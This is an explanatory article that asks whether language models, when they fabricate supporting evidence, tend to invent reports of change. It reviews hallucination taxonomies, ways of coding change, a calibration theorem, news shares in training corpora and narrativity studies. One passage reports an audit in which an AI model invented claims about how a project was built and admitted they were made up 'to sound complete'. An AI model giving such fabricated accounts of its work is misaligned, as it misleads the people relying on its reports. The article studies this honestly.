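# Do language models invent news of change when they fabricate evidence?

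## What the question asks and how invented support is classified

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often support their answers with a fact, an event, a named source or a remark by an official. Some of this support is invented. Researchers have studied how often this happens much more than what kinds of support models invent. One suggestion is that models tend to invent news of a change. For example, a model that gives a false answer about a rule might add that the council reversed the rule last spring, or that a new official has rewritten it.

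### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

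No term in that product measures whether the text is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that accuracy is not the explicit goal of the process. A model produces true sentences to the extent that true continuations are also probable.

The model learns these probabilities from a body of text called the training corpus. Developers run the model over this text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust it towards outputs that people prefer. After these stages the model answers questions instead of merely continuing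 documents, but it still produces one token at a time. It also has some incentive to answer when it should not, because tests that mark answers only as right or wrong reward guessing over admitting ignorance, according to 2025 work by Kalai and others summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026).

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training corpus holds little or nothing, and the model cannot check later events on its own. Many chatbots can search the web and bring newer text into the prompt, but the model must largely take that text on trust. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of forecasting systems built on language models, shows how little a model has to judge such text by. In the study, four models read 975 news passages one at a time, each with the relevant date, and judged whether each was fabricated.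 The models flagged 92% to 100% of the invented articles, but also 20% to 68% of the genuine ones.

### Fabricated support and ordinary error

Hallucination is the usual word for fluent model output that is false, or that the material given to the model does not support. It includes ordinary factual errors in an answer, such as saying that the footballer Lionel Messi still plays for Barcelona, which he left in 2021. It also includes fabricated support, which is a made-up fact, event, source or quotation that a model offers as a reason to believe a claim. A model can cite an invented source for a correct opening time, or a real web page that it misread for a wrong one, so anyone counting fabricated supports has to judge the claim and the support separately.

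Invented references are the familiar kind of fabricated evidence. In *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025), six of the eight systems fabricated 39.8% of the academic references that the testers requested. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to combine real authors or titles with invented details, while Copilot's fabricated references were entirely invented.

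*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering systems, describes a case closer to the kind of support at issue here. The auditor was working through result files with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Alongside accurate tables, the model produced three unsupported claims about how the project was built, including a false account of what one script did. The auditor noticed inconsistencies, went back to the source documents and confronted the model, which replied that the claims were "statements I invented to sound complete" and denied that they were errors of memory. That reply is itself generated text, so it is weak evidence of how the claims arose, but the documents showed that they had no basis. Fabricated support does not have to report a change, since the script claim was a standing claim, one that describes how things are without mentioning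 an earlier state.

### A hypothesis that can fail

A report of change is a statement that one state of affairs held before and a different one holds now. The hypothesis is that such reports are more common among fabricated supports than among true supports given for comparable questions:

P(report of change | fabricated) > P(report of change | true)

The hypothesis is wrong if reports of change are at least as common among true supports as among fabricated ones. Suppose coders found such reports in 30 of 100 fabricated supports. If they also found them in 30 of 100 true supports, there would be no tendency to explain. Examples of fabricated supports, however vivid, are therefore not enough to test the hypothesis, which also requires the base rate, the proportion of true supports that contain a report of change.

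To be comparable, the true supports need to come from the same models, cover the same subjects and answer requests worded the same way. Models have the least to draw on for recent or obscure matters, so one would expect more fabrication there, and recent matters also involve many real changes. A study that compared fabrications about last year's tax rules with true statements about geology would therefore find more claims of change among the fabrications, but the difference would come from the topics. Wording matters because a question such as "Has the rule changed?" can prompt a claim of change whether or not the answer is true.

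Many studies have counted fabrications, some of them carefully, but no published study appears to sort fabricated support by whether it describes a state or reports a change. The hypothesis therefore remains unproven.

### One false claim, five supports

The following example is invented, and so is the city. In Marlow Bay, drivers must pay to park in the centre until 8 pm. A chatbot tells a user that parking is free after 6 pm, and the user asks how it can be sure. Any of these would serve as fabricated support:

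| Form | Invented support |
|---|---|
| Standing claim | The meters in the centre run from 8 am to 6 pm. |
| Statistic | Nine in ten of the city's parking spaces carry no charge in the evening. |
| Citation | Section 14 of the Marlow Bay Parking Code exempts evening parking from charges. |
| Quotation | "We don't charge anyone in the evening," the head of parking told a local paper. |
| Report of change | In March the council moved the end of charging from 8 pm to 6 pm. |

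All five support the same falsehood, and only the last mentions an earlier state. But the forms overlap. The head of parking could have told the paper, "We stopped charging in the evening in March", which is both a quotation and a report of change. A statistic can also report a change ("evening fines have fallen by half since the council cut the hours"). So a coder needs to record both the form of each piece of support (bare statement, statistic, citation or quotation) and whether it reports a change. The hypothesis concerns only whether it reports a change.

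### Deciding what counts as a change

Linguists and literary scholars have long made this distinction. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) surveys the work in linguistics, where the most basic division is between states ("own", "love") and events ("buy", "run"). Verbs for states entail no change, and only some verbs for events do. Reaching a goal is a change of state, but knocking on a door is an event that leaves everything as it was. A list of verbs can't separate states from events, because the same verb can describe either, as "make" does in "she is making a cake" (an event) and "she makes a great host" (a state).

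*Automated Event Annotation in Literary Texts* (Vauth, Hatzel and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition of change from the narrative theorist Wolf Schmid. A change of state needs an initial and a final situation that are alike in one respect and differ in another. To meet this definition, the support must give one thing x and one property P, where P(x) has one value at an earlier time and a different value at a later time. In the parking example, x is the charging period and P is the hour at which it ends. "The council discussed parking in March" reports an event but fails the test, because it describes nothing that differs afterwards.

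Four subtypes cover the changes that the hypothesis has in view:

- Reversal, where the later state undoes the earlier one. "The council has scrapped the evening charge it brought in last year."
- Update, where the same rule or quantity takes a new value. "Charging now ends at 6 pm instead of 8 pm."
- Replacement, where one person or thing takes another's place. "The new head of parking, who took over from Ruth Allard in January, does not charge in the evening."
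- New policy, where a rule appears and there was none before. "In March the city introduced a free-evenings scheme."

Some sentences will fit two of these, and the coder then takes the subtype that the main verb expresses.

It is harder to separate change from no change. A workable rule is to code a report of change only if a reader who knew nothing about the subject could tell from the wording alone that the earlier state was different. "Parking is no longer charged for after six" meets this rule, but "Parking is still free after six" does not, because it means that parking was already free. "Parking is now free after six" suggests a change but does not strictly imply one. Friedrich and her co-authors distinguish hard inferences from softer implicatures such as this. These suggestions of change should go in a separate column, so that an analyst can run the comparison with and without them.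 A promise that charges will end in May does not count, because the change has not happened yet.

This rule follows Gius and Vauth (2022), in *Towards an Event Based Plot Model. A Computational Narratology Approach*, who code what the text presents, not what the coder infers about the world it describes. They also distinguish a broad sense of "event", any change of state, from a narrow sense that requires the change to be unexpected, relevant or otherwise remarkable. The broad sense is safer here because coders would disagree over whether new parking hours are remarkable. But Gius and Vauth's scheme is too strict for this purpose in two respects. They look for the change inside a single verb phrase, whereas a fabricated support can spread it over two sentences ("Charging used to run until eight. It ends at six."). And when Kafka's Gregor Samsa finds himself transformed into an insect, they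 code an act of perception, because the main verb is "found". In a support, the official's quoted words are the evidence, so the coder should look for the change inside the quotation.

When trained students annotated German prose texts for Vauth and his colleagues, they reached a respectable 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they often disagreed about changes of state, the category that matters here, which made up only 93 of 10,382 phrases, under 1%. In Fontane's *Effi Briest*, one annotator classified as ordinary processes three quarters of the phrases that the other had marked as changes. A study of fabricated support should therefore report agreement on change separately from overall agreement.

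Such a study must also be larger if reports of change are rare. By the usual calculation for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 supports in each group, while distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Supports for claims about rules and office-holders surely report change more often than Kafka's verb phrases do, but the rate is unknown, so a pilot count would have to come first.

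Software could do part of this work. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the main events in stories and labelled each by whether the change occurred inside a character, in social relations or in the outside world. Three people assessed its labels on 30 stories. The rubric also counted attempted changes that failed, so the labels would need narrowing before they could be used here.

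### What the existing taxonomies sort by

The standard classifications of hallucination have no category for reports of change, as applying them to the parking example shows. A researcher therefore cannot answer the question just by rereading old data.

The oldest distinction in common use comes from research on machine summaries and translations, where there is always a source text to compare with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm, and such additions may even be true, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes. If the chatbot is given a city notice stating that charges run until 8 pm, the invented 6 pm meter hours are intrinsic. If the notice only lists car parks, both the invented hours and the council's invented decision in March are extrinsic. The label depends on what the notice contains, and a standing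 claim and a report of change can both switch labels when the notice changes.

Huang and colleagues, whose survey first circulated in 2023, judged this too narrow for chatbots, which often answer with no source text. They divided hallucinations into failures of factuality, measured against the real world, and failures of faithfulness, measured against the user's instructions, the supplied context or the output's own logic. They split factuality failures into contradiction, where the output gets a checkable entity or relation wrong, and fabrication, where it makes unverifiable or overblown claims. In their example of fabrication, a model asked about the environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower responds that the construction drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. Extinction is a change from existing to not existing, so the claim satisfies Schmid's definition. Huang and colleagues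 classify it as fabrication because no such tiger ever lived, and a description of the tiger's present habits would have been classified the same way. Cossio reuses the tiger as an example of extrinsic hallucination. Neither Cossio nor Huang and colleagues remark that the invented claim describes a change.

Finer schemes do not help much. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-level scheme with 11 categories at the lowest level. Seven concern faithfulness: the wrong type of task, a missed requirement, contradiction of the input, baseless additions, omissions, self-contradiction and incoherent structure. The other four concern fact. A factual recall error gets a single fact wrong, as in the paper's Messi example, and a factual inference error mixes up several. A fabricated entity is something that does not exist, while fictional attribution is invented information about something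 real.

Under these definitions, the invented council decision would most naturally count as fictional attribution, since the council is real within the example. If the same report of change included a new head of parking who does not exist, it would count as a fabricated entity. An invented quotation from the real head of parking that mentions no change would also count as fictional attribution. Reports of change therefore fall into several categories, each of which also contains other errors, so nobody could work out their number from the category totals. The totals would not help here anyway, because Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of each type into correct answers and chose how many of each to keep.

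Two schemes have categories for time, but neither singles out invented news of change. Cossio lists "temporal disorientation", at 12% of identified cases, but this means outdated or wrongly dated facts, such as the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016. *HalluPeer* (2026), a collection of errors for testing software that checks scientific peer reviews, has a broad "temporal" category and, under "number", a subcategory for invented event years. A standing claim can contain a wrong year, and an invented reversal may have no date. The Messi answer shows the opposite error, since the model missed a real change and gave an old state as current.

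Müller and colleagues observe that the usual taxonomies define every category by the relation between the output and some reference. They object that this leaves out the reader, and it leaves out narrative form for the same reason. A few recent schemes use other principles. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) sorts hallucinations by the stage at which they arise (data, training or use). *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) represents answers as points in a mathematical space and sorts them by their position relative to plausible answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question in different wordings and settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion"; if it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". (Confabulation more commonly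 means filling a gap in knowledge with a coherent invention, without intent to deceive, a sense that comes from the study of memory disorders.) None of these three schemes has a category for invented news of change either.

Published counts use these categories. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 251 of 800 exchanges from real conversations, of which 157 conflicted with fact, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the model's own context. Even a study of AI-written news, *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), sorts hallucinations by whether they can be checked. Its reviewers read 983 generated articles and found factual hallucinations in about 3%, most of them unverifiable and the rest contradicting known facts. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used their own failure types when they audited news assistants. *Confabulation*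 (2024) does measure form and finds hallucinated text more story-like, but a text can resemble a story without reporting that any rule or office-holder has changed.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) probably comes closest to a count by form. Renze took 366 diary-style entries that chatbots had written about her life and checked the central scene of each against her memoirs, talks and other records. Only 12 scenes held up. She grouped the recurring falsehoods into families: invented relations, invented capabilities and events, misattributed facts, and inverted dispositions, such as a fear she never had. "Invented event" is close to the category needed here, but it covers a conference speech as well as a car accident and does not record whether anything was different afterwards. A language model also assigned the original verdicts, Renze was both author and subject, and memoir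 entries call for scenes, unlike questions about parking. Her re-raters agreed well on whether a scene checked out but much less on which kind of failure it was, which is a reason to make change or no change the main decision in any future count and to treat the four subtypes as exploratory.

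## The view that invented support copies the news in the training text

The simplest explanation for invented changes is that models imitate reports of real ones. A model whose training corpus never mentioned parking in Marlow Bay has still processed thousands of texts about parking in other towns. In those texts, a sentence about a charge often names a council, a month, an old hour and a new one. The model is therefore likely to produce a similar sentence about Marlow Bay and fill it with probable names and numbers in place of facts. If much of the writing about rules and office-holders is news, and news mostly reports changes, then many inventions on those subjects will report changes too.

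This explanation requires that a model lacking a fact will often produce a false one in the same style, and that the texts it imitates contain many reports of change. It doesn't require the model to have a special tendency towards change or stories.

### Why a model that predicts well produces falsehoods

A mathematical argument supports the first requirement. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well must produce certain kinds of falsehood at a certain rate, even if every statement in its training corpus is true.

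The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule the way anyone can work out that 17 is less than 252,395. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Opening hours, officials' names and the dates of council votes are mostly arbitrary too. Kalai and Vempala call any plausible statement of this kind a factoid, whether it is true or false.

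They imagine a training corpus of n documents, drawn at random from a fixed source, each with at most one factoid and no errors. They assume that false factoids far outnumber true ones, just as the lunches people could have eaten far outnumber the ones they ate. They also assume that the corpus gives no reason to favour one unseen factoid over another.

The next step in the argument is to estimate how much the corpus has missed. Nobody can count the missing true facts directly, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their total probability. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, divided by n, approximates the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact the corpus does not contain. If many facts have appeared only once, there must be many more that have not appeared at all. For example, if 500 of 1,000 posts about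 lunch each describe a meal that no other post mentions, about half of future posts will describe new meals.

Next comes calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to generated text: among the factoids that a calibrated model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. Such a model cannot keep to the lunches in its corpus. If it did, it would overrate them, because half of real posts describe other lunches. It must give the unseen lunches, taken together, about half of its probability. Since nearly all unseen lunches are false and the model cannot tell which ones took place, nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. The result is a lower bound:

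rate of false factoids ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ n) − miscalibration − error terms

With at least 99% probability, the error terms total at most 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods, plus 7/√n. Both terms are small when the corpus is large and the subject allows many falsehoods. This bound depends heavily on the assumption that unseen factoids are alike. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that assumes less, but *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the theorem, points out that that version's error term grows with the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing.

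### What the theorem implies about the form of inventions

The theorem sets a minimum rate of invention but does not determine what form the inventions take. To prove that the bound is nearly the best possible, Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that memorises the facts in its corpus and, at a rate equal to the share of once-seen facts, picks an unseen factoid at random. If the possible unseen factoids include nine standing claims for every report of change, about 90% of this model's inventions will be standing claims, even if the corpus consists mostly of news about changes. Kalai and Vempala say that this would be a poor language model, but it is calibrated, so calibration alone does not make inventions resemble the true facts.

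A stronger version of the theorem applies the bound separately to each type of fact, provided that the model is calibrated on each type. Kalai and Vempala have in mind types such as article references and social media posts, but one could also treat reports of change and standing claims as two types. Suppose that 8% of training documents contain a report of change found nowhere else, and 4% contain a standing claim found nowhere else. A model calibrated on both types must then put a false report of change in at least about 8% of the documents it generates, and a false standing claim in at least about 4%. These are minimums, so other causes of error could still make false standing claims more common than false reports of change.

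It is unclear which type is more often unique. Kalai and Vempala suggest that public meeting notes contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else, and a good number of those would be small council decisions. But the hours of a small car park may also appear on only one page. Prominent changes, such as a new prime minister, appear in thousands of documents, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get those wrong. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about academic references, which CVs and indexes repeat so often that invented ones probably have some other cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

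The theorem also assumes that no fact goes out of date and that the model generates text without a prompt. It describes models before developers turn them into chatbots. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where its probabilities were much better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after. So the theorem is good evidence that imitating text leads to invention, but it cannot show that a present-day chatbot invents changes.

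The resemblance between inventions and true statements has to come from how well the model predicts text. Kalai and Vempala observe that trigram models, an old kind that predicts each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word and yet mostly generate gibberish. Modern models have learned much longer patterns. The sentence "In March the council moved the end of charging from 8 pm to 6 pm" may be unique, but it follows a narrative template, a recurring pattern of events in which the names and details vary. Here, a body changes an old value to a new one on a given date. A model can learn this template from thousands of true reports without learning the particular fact that belongs in it. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because such admissions of ignorance are rare in its training text.

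### Why news favours change

The second requirement is that the imitated text be full of changes, and news is the obvious candidate. Media scholars call the criteria by which journalists choose stories "news values". Research on them began with Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), a study of how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. It proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. One is frequency, meaning that an event has a better chance if it unfolds in the time between two issues of a newspaper. In the study's example, the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration is reported. Another factor is unexpectedness. A parking charge that has ended at 8 pm for ten years is not tied to a particular day and surprises nobody, so it becomes news only when somebody proposes to change it, changes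 it or breaks the rule.

Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list in *What Is News?* (2017), after studying British newspapers and the stories that readers shared on social media. Their fifteen values include surprise, conflict, drama, bad news and magnitude. Change is not among them, and a story can score well on several without reporting a change. A celebrity interview, a poll or a follow-up on talks that are still deadlocked can make the front page. News values therefore favour events over states, but not all events are changes of state.

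The linguist Teun van Dijk offers a more specific reason in *News as Discourse* (1988). He argues that news reports share a conventional structure, in which the headline and lead summarise the main event and the rest adds earlier events, context, consequences and reactions. A report that sets the main event beside earlier ones often gives both the old state and the new one, and it tends to quote an official. A fabricated support in which the council moves the hour and the head of parking explains why would fit this structure well. A price list or a set of terms and conditions has no set place for an earlier state.

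None of this shows what proportion of statements in the news report a change. Collections of news in which annotators have labelled events do not show it either. ACE 2005, a standard collection of news and other texts for training event-detection software, covers only 33 kinds of event, which its designers chose in advance. Attacks are the most common. The list includes people starting and leaving jobs, but not amendments to rules.

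Researchers can now measure this with the searchable index described in *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026), which covers 1.36 billion news articles from August 2016 to April 2026 and can count any exact phrase across them within milliseconds. Phrase counts alone would not be enough. "Replaced" appears in news of a resignation but also in advice that butter can be replaced with oil, and "charging ends at 6 pm instead of 8 pm" reports a change without any of the obvious words for it. It would be better to use the index to find articles on a topic such as parking charges, then code a random sample by hand. Coders should judge each sentence separately, because the median article is about 2,000 characters long and most articles of that length probably mention some change.

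The index would still need adjusting before it could stand in for a training corpus. Lazzaroni and colleagues keep duplicates, so a news agency's story counts fifty times if fifty papers reprint it, whereas developers of language models usually remove duplicates. The archive also finds articles through machine-readable feeds, so it favours outlets that maintain them.

### How much of the training text is news

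News is a smaller part of the training text than this explanation might suggest. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) classified documents from more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in training corpora. Websites, news articles and blogs together made up over 65% of the documents, but the paper's text gives no separate figure for news. "Websites" here means pages on which companies, organisations and individuals describe themselves, which presumably consist largely of standing claims. For their own experiments, Parmar and colleagues also used a dedicated news collection, which supplied 94 billion of about 1,219 billion English tokens (7.7%), in addition to any news in their web pages.

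*Organize the Web* (2025) gives a direct estimate. Wettig, Lo and colleagues sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 formats, using a small model trained to imitate the labels a large model had given a sample of pages. News articles, defined as journalists' writing on current events, made up 9.0% of the corpus. Announcements by organisations, such as press releases, made up another 3.4%. These are relevant here because a council that changes its parking hours may well issue one.

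Developers then usually filter the corpus for quality, which changes the mixture. Wettig and colleagues examined two filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
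| Organisations' own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Both kinds of news | 12.4% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

The DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu filters both reduce the share of news, DCLM-fasttext by nearly two thirds. FineWeb-Edu also quadruples the share of Wikipedia-style articles. But when Parmar and colleagues trained a quality classifier on human ratings, news and explanatory articles had the highest proportions of high-quality pages.

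These figures are only a rough guide to any particular chatbot. Developers decide how often to sample each source during training, so a collection's share of the stored text can differ from its share of what the model processes. Most leading developers do not publish these choices. The label "news" also leaves out some reports of change. Wettig and colleagues put editorials and long reads in another category, and an encyclopedia article about a mayor will often include her predecessor's name. Blogs, the largest format at 22.9% of the unfiltered corpus, also contain many announcements of change.

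### From the share of news to the share of changes

A simple sum connects these proportions to the form of inventions. If a model's output after a given prompt imitates a mixture of genres, then the share of its statements that report a change is:

P(change | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(change | genre)

The sum runs over all genres, but an example needs only two, news and everything else. Suppose 60% of supports in the style of news report a change, compared with 10% of the rest. Both rates are hypothetical. If 30% of the output imitates news, the share of supports that report a change is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. If a change in the prompt's wording raises the news-like part to 80%, the share becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, even though the training corpus is the same.

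At these rates, each additional ten percentage points of news in the corpus raises the share of changes by five points, so filtering the corpus makes a modest difference. If output imitated the genres in proportion to the corpus, the share of changes would be 16% with the unfiltered corpus, which is 12.4% news, and 12% after DCLM-fasttext filtering, which leaves 4.5% news.

But a prompt changes these proportions. A question phrased like the opening of a news story is much more likely to occur in news than elsewhere, so a model that predicts well is more likely to continue it as news. Suppose some phrasing is ten times as likely in news as in other text. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of news by ten. The share of news then rises from 12.4% to about 59%, and the share of changes from 16% to 39%. In the filtered corpus, the same phrasing raises the share of changes from 12% to 26%. So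 the corpus still matters, but in this example the phrasing of the prompt matters more. A chatbot's later training shifts the proportions again, towards the style of a helpful explanation, whatever the original corpus contained. Experiments on how prompts affect a model's output are therefore an important check on any explanation based on the corpus.

The size of all these effects depends on how much more often invented news-like supports report a change than other invented supports do. If 30% of news-like supports reported a change and 25% of other supports did, even an extreme prompt could move the overall rate by only five percentage points. The rate of reported change within each genre is therefore the most useful unmeasured number.

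If fabricated supports copied the form of true ones, both would report changes equally often, and the hypothesis would be false however many invented changes there were. Imitation can produce an excess only if fabricated supports draw on news more heavily than true ones, which could well happen. A model that has learned Marlow Bay's parking rules may restate them as standing claims, as they appear on the council's own page. A model that has not learned them has only general writing about councils and parking to go on, and much of that may be news. If 30% of true supports and 50% of fabricated ones were in the style of news, the hypothetical rates above would mean that 25% of true supports and 35% of fabricated ones reported changes. But no study has compared the styles of true and fabricated supports in this way.

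### Tracing inventions back to the training text

If the imitation view is right, the training text should contain the pattern of an invention but often not the particular claim. Some evidence comes from *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 language models on nine kinds of task and traced some of the errors to large collections of training text. The researchers checked whether the collection contained the correct fact, the false one, or neither. They traced invented software packages from eight models. Of these, only OLMo had public training data, so for the rest they searched other public collections as likely sources.

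The results varied by task. When models invented names of software packages, between 38% and 72% of the names appeared in the collections, some as names of private files or of packages since withdrawn. Where the names appeared, the models had copied the content itself. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the correct college was usually in the collection. This counts against a simple version of the imitation view, in which models invent only what their training text left out.

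A third task fits the view better. The researchers asked about "the famous meeting" between pairs of people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely occurred in the same document. The models evidently applied a familiar pattern to people it did not fit. But the prompt supplied the meeting, so this does not show which pattern a model would produce unprompted. A meeting also counts as a change only if something is different afterwards.

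Ravichander and colleagues also examined summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Of 50 false statements by OLMo, 46% added something the article did not support, and 30.4% of these additions introduced a detail of time. The researchers checked ten relevant training documents for each traceable addition and found no source for any of them. A model imitating news would be expected to invent dates, but the percentages correspond to only about seven statements, and a date can accompany a claim about a lasting state as easily as one about a change. Among the more capable models as a group, 83% of the errors came from misreporting the article and 17% from adding to it.

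A collection of invented Chinese news is the most suitable material for a direct test. Liang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *UHGEval*, took articles published between January 2015 and January 2017 and gave the opening of each to five Chinese language models, which continued the text without instructions. From the three most fluent continuations, the researchers chose the one whose keywords had the fewest matches in the rest of the article. GPT-4 then marked the unreasonable keywords, and people checked its work. The final collection contains 5,141 of the 17,714 candidates.

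The errors were most frequent in news about sport, the economy and markets, where 31% of keywords were false, compared with 25% to 26% in other news. A count of invented changes may therefore partly reflect what the articles are about. One article in the collection, for example, reports that China added 10.6 million kilowatts of solar capacity in 2014. If a model continued it with a false figure for the capacity that one province had added, it would be falsely reporting a change, but it would have invented only the number, because the article was already about added capacity.

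Liang and colleagues left classifying the inventions by type to future work, so there is no count of how many report a change. But their collection pairs each invented continuation with the journalist's own, so coders could apply the same definition of change to both. Because both continue the same opening, subject and genre would be largely constant. If models only imitate news, changes should be about equally common in both. A clearly higher rate among the inventions would suggest that something else also leads models to invent changes. With more than 5,000 pairs, even a difference between 1% and 2% should be detectable.

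The result would have limits. The researchers chose continuations that departed from the article, so their sample may favour those with many new names and figures. The study would compare models with journalists, rather than a model's false statements with its own true ones. And a continuation of a news story is not a reason offered in support of a claim, so equal rates would leave open whether a chatbot writes in the style of news when a user asks how it can be sure.

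## The view that models fill gaps with stories

On the imitation view, invented evidence resembles whatever text the model has learned to continue. Sui, Duede, Wu and So argue instead in *Confabulation* (2024) that when information is scarce, a model's output drifts towards a story, because a story can connect a few scattered facts. They define confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story, even when there are too few details for one. People also tell stories to make sense of what they only partly know, so Sui and colleagues see the tendency in models as potentially useful as well as a fault.

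On this view, a model that lacked the charging hours for parking in Marlow Bay would produce a short history of them, with a council, a complaint and a decision. "Impulse" can only be a metaphor for a program that computes probabilities. But part of the claim can be tested by checking whether false outputs read more like stories than true ones do.

### Scoring replies for narrativity

Narrativity is the degree to which a text reads as a story. To measure it, Sui and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and non-stories. A text's score, from 0 to 1, is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is a story. When classifiers of this kind were tested on pairs of one story and one non-story, they scored the story higher about 84% of the time.

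They then scored three collections of dialogue whose labels mark each reply as true or hallucinated:

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean, hallucinated | Mean, true | Chance that a hallucinated reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People chatting about Wikipedia topics | 0.620 | 0.518 | 65% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 0.655 | 0.638 | 53% |
| BEGIN | Mostly GPT-2 and other early models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 64% |

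The last column is an estimate from the published means and standard deviations, assuming bell-shaped distributions, and 50% would mean no difference. Hallucinated replies have the higher mean in all three collections, but the difference is slight in HaluEval. The medians there are 0.669 and 0.664, and a quarter of the true replies score above 0.768, compared with 0.759 for the hallucinated ones.

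Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts from a reply's score x whether it is hallucinated:

P(hallucinated | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631x))

The coefficient of 0.631 means that going from the lowest possible score to the highest multiplies the odds of hallucination by e^0.631, or about 1.9. Replies rarely differ that much. Between scores of 0.5 and 0.6, roughly the gap between true and hallucinated replies in FaithDial, the predicted probability rises only from 66.5% to 67.8%. The probability is already high at 0.5 because the regression counts partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated.

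The effect is statistically clear, with a standard error of only 0.059, but small. It may be understated. The paper says the regression covers FaithDial and BEGIN, but it has 43,842 observations, exactly the number of replies in all three collections. Pooling them would weaken the link, because HaluEval's replies score high and only half are false, while FaithDial's score lower and 87% are at least partly false.

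The theory also depends on stories being coherent, because their coherence is supposed to make them good at filling gaps. Sui and colleagues scored the dialogues with a second program that detects incoherence, and found that coherence rises with narrativity, but here too the link is weak. A reply that scores 0.6 for narrativity has a predicted coherence of 0.658, against 0.650 for one that scores 0.5. The regression's pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictor does not help at all, is 0.004. Sui and colleagues do not claim that narrativity produces coherence.

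### What the three collections can show

FaithDial, the largest of the three, is evidence about people. Volunteers and workers wrote its original replies for an earlier project, in which they chatted about a topic with source text available. Annotators later marked whatever the source did not support. People chatting this way may well add anecdotes, which fits the idea that humans fill gaps with stories but cannot show that models do.

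A model wrote HaluEval's false replies, but the dataset's designers had asked it for plausible falsehoods. Only BEGIN contains errors that models made without being asked to, and those models include GPT-2, from 2019. GPT-2's replies are a poor guide to how a chatbot with instruction training and web search behaves.

Another difficulty is that the "true" group in FaithDial includes replies that annotators classed as generic or uncooperative. A reply such as "I'm not sure about that" contains no falsehood and no story, so it would score low on narrativity whatever the model or person knew. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing replies that offer information with replies that don't. HaluEval has no such categories and shows almost no gap, as one would expect if bland replies were responsible, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. The regression's only predictor is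 narrativity, so it does not adjust for length or content. A fairer test would keep only the true replies that supply a fact.

### From a story to a change

A story need not report a change. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measures narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5: agency (how prominent the people who act and feel are), event sequencing (how clearly the text orders events in time) and world building (how vivid the setting is). Only event sequencing has much to do with change, and a sequence of events can leave everything as it was.

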